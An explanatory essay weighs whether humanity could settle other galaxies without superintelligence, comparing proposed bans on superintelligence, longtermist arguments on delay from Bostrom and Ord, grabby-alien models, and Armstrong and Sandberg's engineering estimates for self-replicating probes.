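# Whether reaching the cosmic endowment requires superintelligence or only human civilization with tool AI

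## What are the cosmic endowment, tool AI and a permanent ban?

The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. Nearly all of it is in other stars and galaxies. The idea matters to a current dispute over AI policy. Tens of thousands of people, many of them scientists, want governments to prohibit superintelligence, an intellect that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Under a permanent ban, humanity would lose almost everything it might have had if only a superintelligence could settle other galaxies, but the loss would be far smaller if people could do it with more limited machines.

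### The endowment and its size

The expansion of space is accelerating, and sufficiently distant galaxies recede so quickly that a craft launched today would never catch them, even at close to the speed of light. The reachable universe is the region such a craft could still get to. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts it at about 4 billion galaxies, citing a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The figure refers to bright galaxies and depends on the craft's speed. Gravity binds these galaxies into clusters. The clusters will move out of each other's reach, but galaxies within a cluster will stay within reach of one another for trillions of years, so the essay treats the cluster as the unit of settlement.

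The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, but a civilization that settled all of them and went no further would hold only one of the endowment's four billion galaxies. Proof that humans could reach the nearest stars would therefore leave largely open whether they could reach the rest of the endowment.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, and often most, in deciding what to do now. Longtermists care about the endowment because of how many lives, or how much of whatever else they value, it could support. They most want to avoid an existential catastrophe, which means either human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent ban could cause such a loss even if it killed nobody. Most longtermists would call it a catastrophe if humanity lived comfortably on Earth until the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable,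 when it could have settled the galaxies instead.

Not all arguments about superintelligence start from the cosmic endowment. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers only people who already exist, from an impersonal one, which also counts all possible future generations. It analyzes the person-affecting case and leaves the impersonal one for future work. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if superintelligence lowered everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. A longtermist cannot rely on this result, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

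For the longtermist, the cost of a permanent ban comes down to a ratio:

share of value kept = (expected value of the future under a permanent ban) ÷ (expected value of the future if someone builds superintelligence)

Both quantities are expected values, so the chance that superintelligence kills everyone lowers the denominator. Someone who thinks that outcome is nearly certain could therefore put the ratio above one.

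### Tools, agents and superintelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) ranks AI systems on three scales instead of the common single scale of intelligence. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. His three scales are autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system can be high on one scale and low on the others.

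A protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and computes the shape into which the protein folds, far better than any human could. It can do little else, and it does nothing until someone supplies a sequence. A Mars rover has to act more independently, because radio signals from Earth take minutes to reach it and nobody can steer it in real time. It picks its own way around rocks, but with modest competence and within a very small range of tasks. A general autonomous researcher that could choose a question in any field, plan the experiments and run the project for months without supervision would rank high on all three scales of capability, generality and autonomy.

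Aguirre reserves the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems with this combination, with each property at or above the level of the most capable humans. Superintelligence goes far beyond that level. He draws his line at the combination because it would allow machines to replace people wholesale, and because he doubts that anyone could control a system with its own goals and with abilities that exceed ours. If a system lacks one of the properties, he thinks societies can govern its risks as they govern those of other powerful technologies. The distinction may be less clear in practice, since Aguirre also expects people to join tools into larger systems under human oversight, and a big enough collection of narrow tools, with a program that chooses among them, starts to look general.

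An agent is a system that chooses its own actions over time in pursuit of a goal. Agents can be narrow or general, and weak or strong; the rover is narrow and weak. In the strict sense, tool AI answers questions, computes or carries out bounded tasks under human direction, and has no open-ended goals of its own. Aguirre uses "Tool AI" more loosely, for systems that avoid the triple combination and remain under meaningful human control.

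This looseness becomes a problem for machines that leave the solar system. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. Even at the nearest star, it would wait more than eight years for Earth to answer a question, so it is an agent on any definition. If the probe is narrow, it passes the first half of Aguirre's test because it lacks the dangerous combination, but it is hard to see how it passes the second. Whether "tool AI" can settle the galaxy therefore depends partly on which half of the test one applies.

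Definitions of superintelligence also vary. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute's press release for its campaign (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, requires it to be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, define it by its danger, as any AI whose superhuman cognition would let it "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A machine that could only design engines, even if it did so better than any engineer, would not meet any of these definitions.

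### What current proposals would prohibit

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Signatories interpret the statement differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, took it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023. The text supports both readings, because the prohibition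 could be lifted once both conditions were met but has no end date and would be permanent if either condition were never met.

Aguirre proposes four measures. Governments would track the computation used to train and run AI, and would set hard caps on both, enforced partly through security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability for harm, while makers of more limited systems would get safe harbours. Regulation would tighten with the level of risk. Aguirre leaves open the possibility that humanity will eventually choose to build "more sovereign systems", once it has the science and the institutions to do so safely.

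Yudkowsky and Soares go into the most detail. Article I of their draft forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means", or to permit work that materially advances toward it. Since nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before training it, the treaty limits computation as a stand-in for capability. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
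|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, and an international agency may monitor or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, unless the agency grants an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden, unless the agency grants an exception |

A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost around $500,000 in 2025. A run at the upper limit would take the same chips about two years. That limit is somewhat below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. States would have to move any cluster larger than sixteen H100s into declared, monitored facilities. As a last resort, the draft authorizes sabotage or military strikes against anyone who builds superintelligence regardless.

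Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares heads. Their agreement keeps the same main thresholds but puts the United States and China in charge. It also restricts research on AI algorithms. They add this restriction because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, so a cap on computation alone would soon be ineffective, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

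These details determine what tools a civilization under a lasting ban would have. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among the narrow applications that the agreement permits, and people could keep using the AI systems they already had. As long as the restrictions held, general-purpose models would stay close to their level when the agreement took effect, and engineers in the following centuries would work with those models and with specialised systems. A ban on superintelligence alone, with no cap on computation or research, would leave these engineers much better equipped but would be much harder to enforce.

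### Does anyone propose "never"?

The treaty drafted by Yudkowsky and Soares would be "of unlimited duration". Bostrom says in a note that they nevertheless seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay. He adds that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the planet through the transition.

Their text supports him on the main point. The preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions". In the annotations to the draft treaty, they write that the aim is prevention for as long as necessary, and that treaties of unlimited duration do not always last forever. One of their examples is the 1947 trade agreement GATT, whose rules a later treaty absorbed. They also mention that a more ambitious treaty could set out how AI development might one day continue. An article in Truthdig, which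 criticizes the book for not conveying this view, quotes a 2024 MIRI report as saying that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". Malo Bourgon of MIRI told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could properly steer would be a great thing to build at some point.

Scher and colleagues expect a halt of potentially decades and suggest conditions that might end it. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Ending the halt would also require an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, cautious project under global monitoring.

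So the leading advocates of a ban are asking for delay. A few signatories of the Statement seem to want something more permanent. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry calls it "a frontier too far". But both are talking about the benefits AI could bring to people now, and neither mentions other galaxies.

A permanent ban might come about without anyone choosing it. Bostrom worries that a moratorium presented as brief could become what he calls a "permaban". In one scenario he describes, the people with influence over the decision are always fairly young and healthy. Each cohort has good personal reasons to wait a few decades, and when those decades have passed, a new cohort is in charge with the same reasons. Competition between states or companies would normally break this pattern, but a tightly enforced global agreement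 removes that competition, so Bostrom thinks this kind of prohibition is the most likely to become permanent. His argument is a conjecture about institutions with no historical case behind it, but it is a reason to study a permanent ban even though few people defend one.

### Three versions of a ban

A ban that lasts forever can still be wide or narrow, and the width decides which machines remain available for the journey.

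The **superintelligence-only ban** is the narrowest. It permits any kind of AI up to roughly the human level, including general agents, and it follows the literal wording of the Statement. It may also be the least stable. As *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* observes, software of merely human intelligence would think faster than people, pool what its copies had learned and be easily copied. A large population of such systems might amount to a superintelligence, or build one. For much the same reason, Scher and colleagues want development to stop before it reaches AGI that could automate AI research.

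The **general-agent ban** forbids every AI system that is both general and autonomous, even one no smarter than a person. It is stricter than Aguirre's line, which forbids such systems only if they are also highly intelligent. Narrow agents remain legal, and so do general systems that act only under human direction.

The **digital-minds ban** also prohibits all minds that run on computers, including artificial minds and whole brain emulations, which are detailed software copies of particular human brains. The two narrower bans allow emulations as long as nobody enhances them into superintelligences.

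| System | Superintelligence-only ban | General-agent ban | Digital-minds ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mars rover or narrow probe | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| General autonomous researcher at human level | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Emulation of a human brain | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Superintelligence | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

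None of the proposals above sets out to ban brain emulation, but the draft treaty might do so by accident. It defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and an emulated person would do all of that. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the definition may be too broad, though they have spellcheckers and image recognition in mind.

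## Why would a longtermist accept delay but not a permanent ban?

Longtermists judge a permanent ban on superintelligence very differently from a long pause, even though the two could look exactly alike for the first century. On a cosmic scale, humanity might lose almost everything under a permanent ban but would lose almost nothing from a pause. This reasoning goes back to *Astronomical Waste*, a short 2003 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what humanity loses by settling space later instead of sooner.

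### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom points out that the energy of stars could support people, but it is being lost into empty space and cannot be recovered. To estimate the loss, he assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds about 10¹³ stars. He calculates that every second of delay forfeits about 10¹⁴ potential lives if an average star could support ten billion biological humans, and about 10²⁹ if minds can run on computers.

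Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total of wellbeing, should in practice maximize the chance that humanity settles space at all and hardly worry about the date. A second of delay wastes one second's output of a resource that will last for billions of years, while an existential catastrophe wastes all of it. He estimates that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If galaxies stay usable for at least a billion years, waiting 10 million years uses up at most 1% of that time, which is consistent with the order of magnitude of his estimate.

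For someone who thinks the future is in serious danger, each added percentage point of survival probability justifies an even longer delay. Raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% increases the expected value of the future by about 1%, while raising it from 10% to 11% increases it by 10% and so justifies roughly ten times as much delay. Both results assume that a life beginning ten million years from now counts as much as one beginning today.

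### How quickly galaxies slip out of reach

Waiting has a second physical cost, because the accelerating expansion of space keeps shrinking the reachable universe. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, worked out how large this cost is. Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculates that a light signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. That radius shrinks by about one light-year every year, measured on today's scale of distances. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost in a year is three times the fractional change in radius:

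3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 ÷ 5.5 billion

Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies, or about three galaxies out of roughly 20 billion. (He counts more than the four billion bright galaxies mentioned earlier, but the proportion lost does not depend on the count.) A delay of 50 million years would lose about 1%, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. These proportions are nearly the same for any craft travelling at between 2% and 100% of the speed of light, although a slower craft can reach far fewer galaxies to begin with.

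In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) thinks the disappearance of whole galaxies does not call for a "grand strategy of haste", because what matters is the fraction lost. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves humanity's chance of surviving until launch, the speed of the spacecraft, or the quality of what people do when they arrive by one part in 5 billion. A hundred-year moratorium, longer than the decades that MIRI's authors expect, would put about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe out of reach. A longtermist would accept it if it lowered the risk from superintelligence by any perceptible amount and raised no other risk by as much.

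The case for delay depends far more on the risk of other catastrophes during the wait than on the galaxies that recede out of reach. If each year of waiting carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unrelated catastrophe that ends civilization, a century of delay reduces the expected future by about 1%. That is roughly half a million times the loss from receding galaxies over the same period.

How much the wasted starlight matters is less clear. Ord says that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lifetimes, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as light. The starlight lost before a civilization arrived would make little difference if it could exploit black holes, but more if it could only build solar collectors. The loss from delay therefore depends partly on the technology humanity ends up with.

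These figures all assume the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Ord points out that some evidence casts doubt on this assumption. If the expansion turned out not to accelerate, the limits he describes might not apply, in which case the main physical reason to hurry would disappear.

### Could somebody else get there first?

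The calculation so far leaves out other civilizations. If any are also expanding, galaxies that humanity could physically reach may already be occupied when it arrives.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that this is likely. They start from the puzzle that humanity seems implausibly early. If life has to pass through n very improbable steps before it produces a technological civilization, the chance of completing them within a time t grows as tⁿ. They take six as a middle estimate of n for a large region of space. This strongly favours late arrivals, especially on planets around small stars that burn for trillions of years. More than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are few such steps and planets stay habitable for a fairly short time.

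Their explanation is that civilizations like ours have a deadline, because they can appear only where "grabby" civilizations haven't yet arrived. Grabby civilizations expand quickly, lose territory only to one another, and visibly transform what they hold. To put numbers on the model, they treat the present as a typical date for a grabby civilization to be born. They infer that grabby civilizations expand very fast, because we would see slower ones as large altered regions in our sky. On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and humanity could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the top of that range is well under 1% of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, so if the model is right, the cosmic endowment is much smaller than the physical limit, with or without superintelligence.

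*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), by the Columbia University astronomer Kipping, notes that critics have challenged the assumption about hard steps and therefore builds a simpler model without it. The model's only inputs are the rate at which galaxies produce some self-spreading technology, how fast it spreads, and the earliest date it could start. If it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half of the universe would be full by now if just one galaxy in a million had ever produced it. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), which describes the paper as a preprint submitted to *Astrobiology*, stresses that even if nearly every civilization refrained from building such machines, those built by a single exception would still fill the sky.

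Nobody has seen such an expansion, perhaps because launches are so rare that humanity has no rivals within reach. Alternatively, much of the universe may already be full, and we live in one of the gaps because observers like us could not arise anywhere else. Kipping shows that the choice between these explanations depends partly on how we reason from the fact that we exist. Under one disputed rule, which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, the most likely share of the universe already filled is about 63%. He also warns that his model is too simple to extend into the far future, so it can't predict when we would meet another civilization.

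The meeting times from Hanson and colleagues do allow a rough estimate of what delay would cost. Suppose that humanity and its rivals expand at the same speed, that the rivals are equally far away on every side, and that the two would meet in T years if humanity set out now. If humanity waits d years instead, the rivals use those years to advance, and the meeting point moves closer to Earth. The share of humanity's territory that remains is

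(1 − d ÷ 2T)³

This ignores the expansion of space, but it is accurate enough to compare with Ord's figures. The first column of losses below gives them as a share of the whole reachable universe, and the other two give them as shares of the smaller territory that humanity could have claimed before meeting another civilization.

| Delay | Loss to cosmic expansion (Ord) | Loss to rivals, if T is 2 billion years | Loss to rivals, if T is 200 million years |
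|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 7% | 58% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 58% | 100% |

With the nearest rivals, the loss reaches 1% after about 1.3 million years, much sooner than Bostrom's exchange rate implies. But a century of delay would still lose less than one millionth of the endowment. Rivals are a reason not to wait tens of millions of years, and no one in the dispute over superintelligence proposes waiting that long.

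Galaxies held by aliens are also not obviously a loss. A longtermist who cares about wellbeing wherever it occurs could be glad that aliens are using them, provided the aliens live good lives. The same longtermist would consider the galaxies wasted if they contained only machines that copied themselves and felt nothing.

### Why "never" is different

The losses in the table build up slowly. Even after a delay of about 150 billion years, humanity would still have the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, the small cluster that includes the Milky Way. If settling other stars requires superintelligence, a permanent ban is worse than such a delay, because people could never leave the solar system to use the rest of their own galaxy. Bostrom's 2003 argument would then count against the ban. He preferred safety to speed because safety raises the probability that settlement eventually happens, and the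 ban would reduce that probability to zero.

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, including extinction and permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Stagnation could take three forms: civilization might collapse and never recover, it might collapse and recover repeatedly, or progress might level off. A permanent ban on superintelligence would most resemble the last. In 2025, Bostrom told the interviewer Adam Ford that never developing superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe.

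A longtermist can put even a peaceful civilization confined to Earth in the same category as extinction, because both forgo almost all of the future's potential value. Suppose that extinction achieves none of that value, a civilization confined to Earth achieves a trillionth of it, and a successful expansion achieves half. The difference between the first two outcomes could amount to a great many happy lives, and a longtermist need not dismiss it, but it is tiny compared with what expansion would achieve.

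The argument has the following structure:

1. Nearly all of the value that the future could hold depends on resources beyond the solar system.
2. Humanity cannot reach and use those resources without superintelligence. **(This is the premise in dispute.)**
3. Under a permanent ban, nobody ever builds superintelligence.
4. So a permanent ban forfeits nearly all of the value that the future could hold.
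5. A permanent loss of nearly all that value is an existential catastrophe, even if it kills nobody.
6. So a permanent ban is an existential catastrophe.

Premise 3 only defines a fully effective ban, and premise 5 follows from the usual definition of existential catastrophe. Most longtermists accept premise 1, though one can reject it, for example by holding that a good civilization does not become much more valuable by growing a billionfold. Premise 2 is a claim about engineering, biology and institutions, and it does not follow from longtermism.

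The definition of technological maturity can make premise 2 seem better supported than it is. If maturity means having nearly all the capabilities that physics allows, and physics allows superintelligence, then a civilization without superintelligence is probably immature by definition. It would count as permanently stagnant even if it had settled a billion galaxies and filled them with flourishing people, but that label wouldn't show that it had lost anything of value. Bostrom's 2013 definition is less vulnerable because it requires economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A civilization might conceivably get close to that maximum with many specialised tools, though whether it could is again a factual question.

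Some longtermists defend something like premise 2 by arguing that technology would stagnate permanently without advanced AI. They also expect that governing societies spread across many stars, or managing self-replicating probes, would require autonomous machines that can plan. Even if both claims are true, they do not establish premise 2 as stated, because a machine can plan and understand its own situation without greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains, and the superintelligence-only ban permits such machines. The argument is stronger against a general-agent ban, but it must still show that narrow agents would not be enough.

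### Comparing the two paths

Premise 2 is also stronger than an opponent of the ban needs. Perhaps people could settle the galaxies without superintelligence but would be less likely to succeed, or would reach fewer of them, or would make poorer use of what they found. Any of these would reduce the value of the future without bringing it to zero. To keep the possibilities apart, one can write the expected value of each path as a product of four factors:

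**expected value = chance of surviving until launch × chance of developing and using the technology × resources reached × value per unit of resource**

This formula is a bookkeeping device made up for this comparison and does not come from Bostrom, Ord or any of the other authors. Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones having gone well. The second, for example, is the chance that a civilization that survives then develops and uses the technology. The formula leaves out what happens within the solar system because that is negligible under premise 1.

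The share of value kept under a ban is the ban's product divided by the other path's. A ban could raise the first factor by removing the danger that superintelligence kills everyone, but could also lower it if people then had to face other dangers for much longer with weaker tools. The second factor covers premise 2 in its strict form. If this factor is zero under a ban, the whole product is zero, however much safety the ban brings. The third depends heavily on speed, since the volume a craft can reach grows with the cube of its velocity. Ord notes that a civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light reaches only a thousandth as much matter as one travelling at the speed of light. The fourth depends on who or what lives in the settled galaxies and how well their lives go.

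In an example with invented numbers, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving if it builds superintelligence and a 90% chance of then developing the technology, and the other two factors are 1. The product is 0.45. Under the ban, the chance of survival is 80% and each of the other three factors is one half, so the product is 0.1. The share of value kept is then about 22%, so the loss is severe but far from total. If the chance of surviving superintelligence were only 10%, the product for that path would fall to 0.09, the share of value kept would rise above 100%, and the permanent ban would be the better choice.

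The same formula applies to a temporary pause. Each year of delay reduces the resources reached by about one part in 5 billion, or somewhat more if there are rivals. Humanity then builds superintelligence with whatever it has learned in the meantime. If the pause raises the chance of survival from 10% to 50%, the expected value goes from 0.09 back to 0.45, more than four times that of the permanent ban in this example. A longtermist who expects safety research to make that much progress has a strong reason to want the pause to end eventually. One who expects no progress would compare the permanent ban with the original 10% chance of survival, and might prefer to keep the ban.

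## What does it take physically to reach other stars and galaxies?

Premise 2, that humanity cannot reach and use resources beyond the solar system without superintelligence, is partly a claim about engineering. The most thorough study of that engineering is *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which is also the source of the figure of four billion reachable galaxies. To investigate why no aliens have arrived here, Armstrong and Sandberg asked how hard it would be for humans to reach other galaxies. They conclude that a single solar system could send self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy, using about as much energy as the Sun gives off in six hours.

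Their method is exploratory engineering, which means designing machines that nobody can build yet but that known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly make. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature. They therefore expect self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence within a few thousand years, since bacteria already copy themselves and brains already think. These might take the form of reprogrammed cells or modified animal brains. They also assume that any task that can be performed can be automated, including building factories. The size of a job is then no obstacle, because machines can build more machines until there are enough.

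The assumption about nature is the safer one, since living things already do what it requires. The assumption of full automation has less evidence, because nobody has yet run even a small industry, from mine to finished chip, without human labour.

### What the craft must carry

A probe does not need to carry a colony if it can build one out of local rock, but estimates of what it does need to carry differ by a factor of 17 million. At the heavy end is a fusion-powered, self-replicating probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980. Its replicating part weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg treat this as an upper limit and prefer a figure of 30 grams, including the AI and the manipulator arms. They get there by analogy with living things: the smallest acorn weighs a gram and grows into an oak. (A ship with couples and a factory on board would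 also count as a self-replicating probe, but it would weigh thousands of tonnes.)

The analogy with an acorn is loose, because an acorn grows in soil and air that other organisms have prepared, and it only has to make a tree. A probe on an airless asteroid would have to refine metals and eventually build solar collectors, launchers and nuclear engines. The two authors point out that it would have lasers and a knowledge of chemistry that no plant has. But their 30-gram figure is still a guess without a design behind it, whereas Freitas worked out every stage of replication.

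### Taking Mercury apart

The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a very large set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors would be made from material mined on Mercury, which is rich in iron and already close to the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to surround the Sun with iron mirrors half a millimetre thick.

The first round of construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. This close to the Sun, they receive about 9 gigawatts. A third of that becomes usable power, and a tenth of the usable power goes into launching material off the planet. Each kilogram takes about 9 megajoules, so the machines can launch 33 kilograms a second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of this material is suitable for collectors, enough to make roughly 670 square kilometres of them. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for processing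 a load and moving it into orbit. The new collectors then beam their power back to Mercury, and the next round begins with hundreds of times as much energy. About six rounds are enough to dismantle the planet. By their calculation, this would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

Because the growth is exponential, the job would take only a few centuries even if each round took 50 years. But the mines, refineries and launchers would have to multiply as fast as the power supply, with nobody on site, and no one has a detailed plan for that. Muehlhauser interviewed Sandberg about the paper in 2014 (*Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*). Sandberg called the classic design for a self-replicating factory, a NASA study from 1980, "ancient by now", and put a better one on his list of work still to do.

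### Launching and braking

A rocket that had to accelerate itself to these speeds would need an enormous amount of fuel, so the swarm would power fixed launchers instead. The paper mostly considers coilguns, long rows of electromagnetic coils that pull a craft along without touching it, and assumes that half the electrical energy becomes kinetic energy. It gives no length for the gun, but at an acceleration of 40,000 times Earth's gravity, reaching 80% of light speed would take a track about as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that such launchers looked feasible but cumbersome, and that lasers might work better.

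There is no launcher at the other end, so the craft has to carry its own means of stopping. The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass it needs at launch:

m₀ = m₁ × exp[artanh(v ÷ c) ÷ (u ÷ c)]

Here m₁ is the payload, v the speed it has to lose, c the speed of light and u the speed of the exhaust. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, accounts for relativity and grows without limit as v approaches c.

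Suppose a 30-gram payload arrives at 80% of light speed and brakes with a fusion rocket. Fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, turns 0.375% of the fuel's mass into energy. After a 5% deduction for engines and structure, the exhaust speed is 8.43% of light speed. The calculation then goes:

- artanh(0.8) = 1.099
- 1.099 ÷ 0.0843 = 13.03
- exp(13.03) ≈ 457,000
- 457,000 × 30 grams ≈ 14 tonnes

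Speed and exhaust are both in the exponent, so small changes in either have enormous effects. With the same engine, 30 grams would need a craft of only 20 kilograms to brake from 50% of light speed, and one of more than a billion tonnes to brake from 99%. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore give each type of engine a speed it can cope with, and round the masses up:

| Braking method | Launch speed | Craft with 30 g payload | Bright galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500-tonne payload |
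|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last row relies on the expansion of space to slow the craft down, which works only for the most distant galaxies.

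The launch times are how long the whole swarm would take to collect the energy. They are not realistic launch schedules, since launching 1.5 billion fusion craft in six hours would mean 70,000 launches a second. A civilization that set aside 1% of the swarm's output would have enough energy for all of them in 25 days. Each craft needs about as much energy as the world now uses in three years.

For the heavy payload, fuel can run out long before energy does. Using fission to brake a 500-tonne payload from 50% of light speed requires a craft of about 500 million tonnes, nearly all of it uranium-235. The paper estimates that Mercury contains 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, enough for about forty craft. Reactors that convert ordinary uranium into usable fuel could raise this to a few thousand, far short of the 231 million the plan requires.

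### Why speed and mass matter more than the launch date

A craft at 99% of light speed travels about twice as fast as one at 50%, but because of cosmic expansion it gets more than three times as far, and it can reach 36 times as many galaxies. A year's delay costs about one part in 5 billion, as Ord calculated. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives a rule for weighing one against the other. If a craft could leave now at speed v₁, or after d years at the higher speed v₂, the later one arrives first at distance L whenever

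L ÷ v₁ − L ÷ v₂ > d

For a probe travelling near the speed of light to a galaxy a billion light-years away, delaying the launch by up to about a million years is worthwhile if it makes the probe 0.1% faster. Nearby stars justify much shorter waits. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) uses a similar calculation for very light probes to show that humans could reach the ten nearest bright stars within a century, even if launches began only after 45 years and probes were then held back for better technology.

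Stopping to relaunch can partly make up for a slow craft, because the expansion of the universe gradually reduces a coasting craft's speed relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg reports that at 50% of light speed, one stop every billion years raises the maximum distance from 4 billion to 7.5 billion light-years, nearly as far as a craft at 80% of light speed gets without stopping. The larger range contains more than six times as many galaxies, but the probe would have to build a new launcher at every stop.

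Heavier probes must either travel more slowly or use more energy to launch. By the rocket equation, a 500-tonne payload that travels at 10% of light speed and brakes by fusion needs a craft of about 1,600 tonnes. Launching it takes slightly less energy than launching the 30-gram payload at 80% of light speed. So people who could build only heavy probes could still settle the Milky Way. But at that speed, unless the probes stopped to relaunch, they would reach fewer than a million galaxies, about one five-thousandth as many as craft travelling at 99% of light speed.

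### Dust

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points of their design. At 99% of light speed, a grain that weighs 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. They assume that the craft has a front of one square centimetre, carries no shield, and survives anything smaller than that. To expect one arrival, a civilization has to send

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

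craft, where d is the distance, A the area of the front and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies R comes to about 31, which they round up to 40. For the slower craft it is below two.

With ten times as much dust, R for the longest trip rises to about 700 trillion. The two authors warn that reaching anything outside the Local Group would then become problematic, but by their own formula, keeping to 40 craft per galaxy would still leave about 4 million galaxies within reach. Ten times the dust would cut the reachable distance to a tenth, and so the number of reachable galaxies to a thousandth. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that even dust 36 times denser than they had assumed would leave the local supercluster within reach.

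A frontal area of one square centimetre is harder to defend. Fifteen tonnes of material as dense as water would form a needle 150 kilometres long behind a front that small. Armstrong and Sandberg say only that the craft could fold up that tightly while it coasts. If the front were one square metre, the exponent would be 10,000 times larger and no number of unshielded craft would be enough. A fusion-braked craft therefore almost certainly needs a shield.

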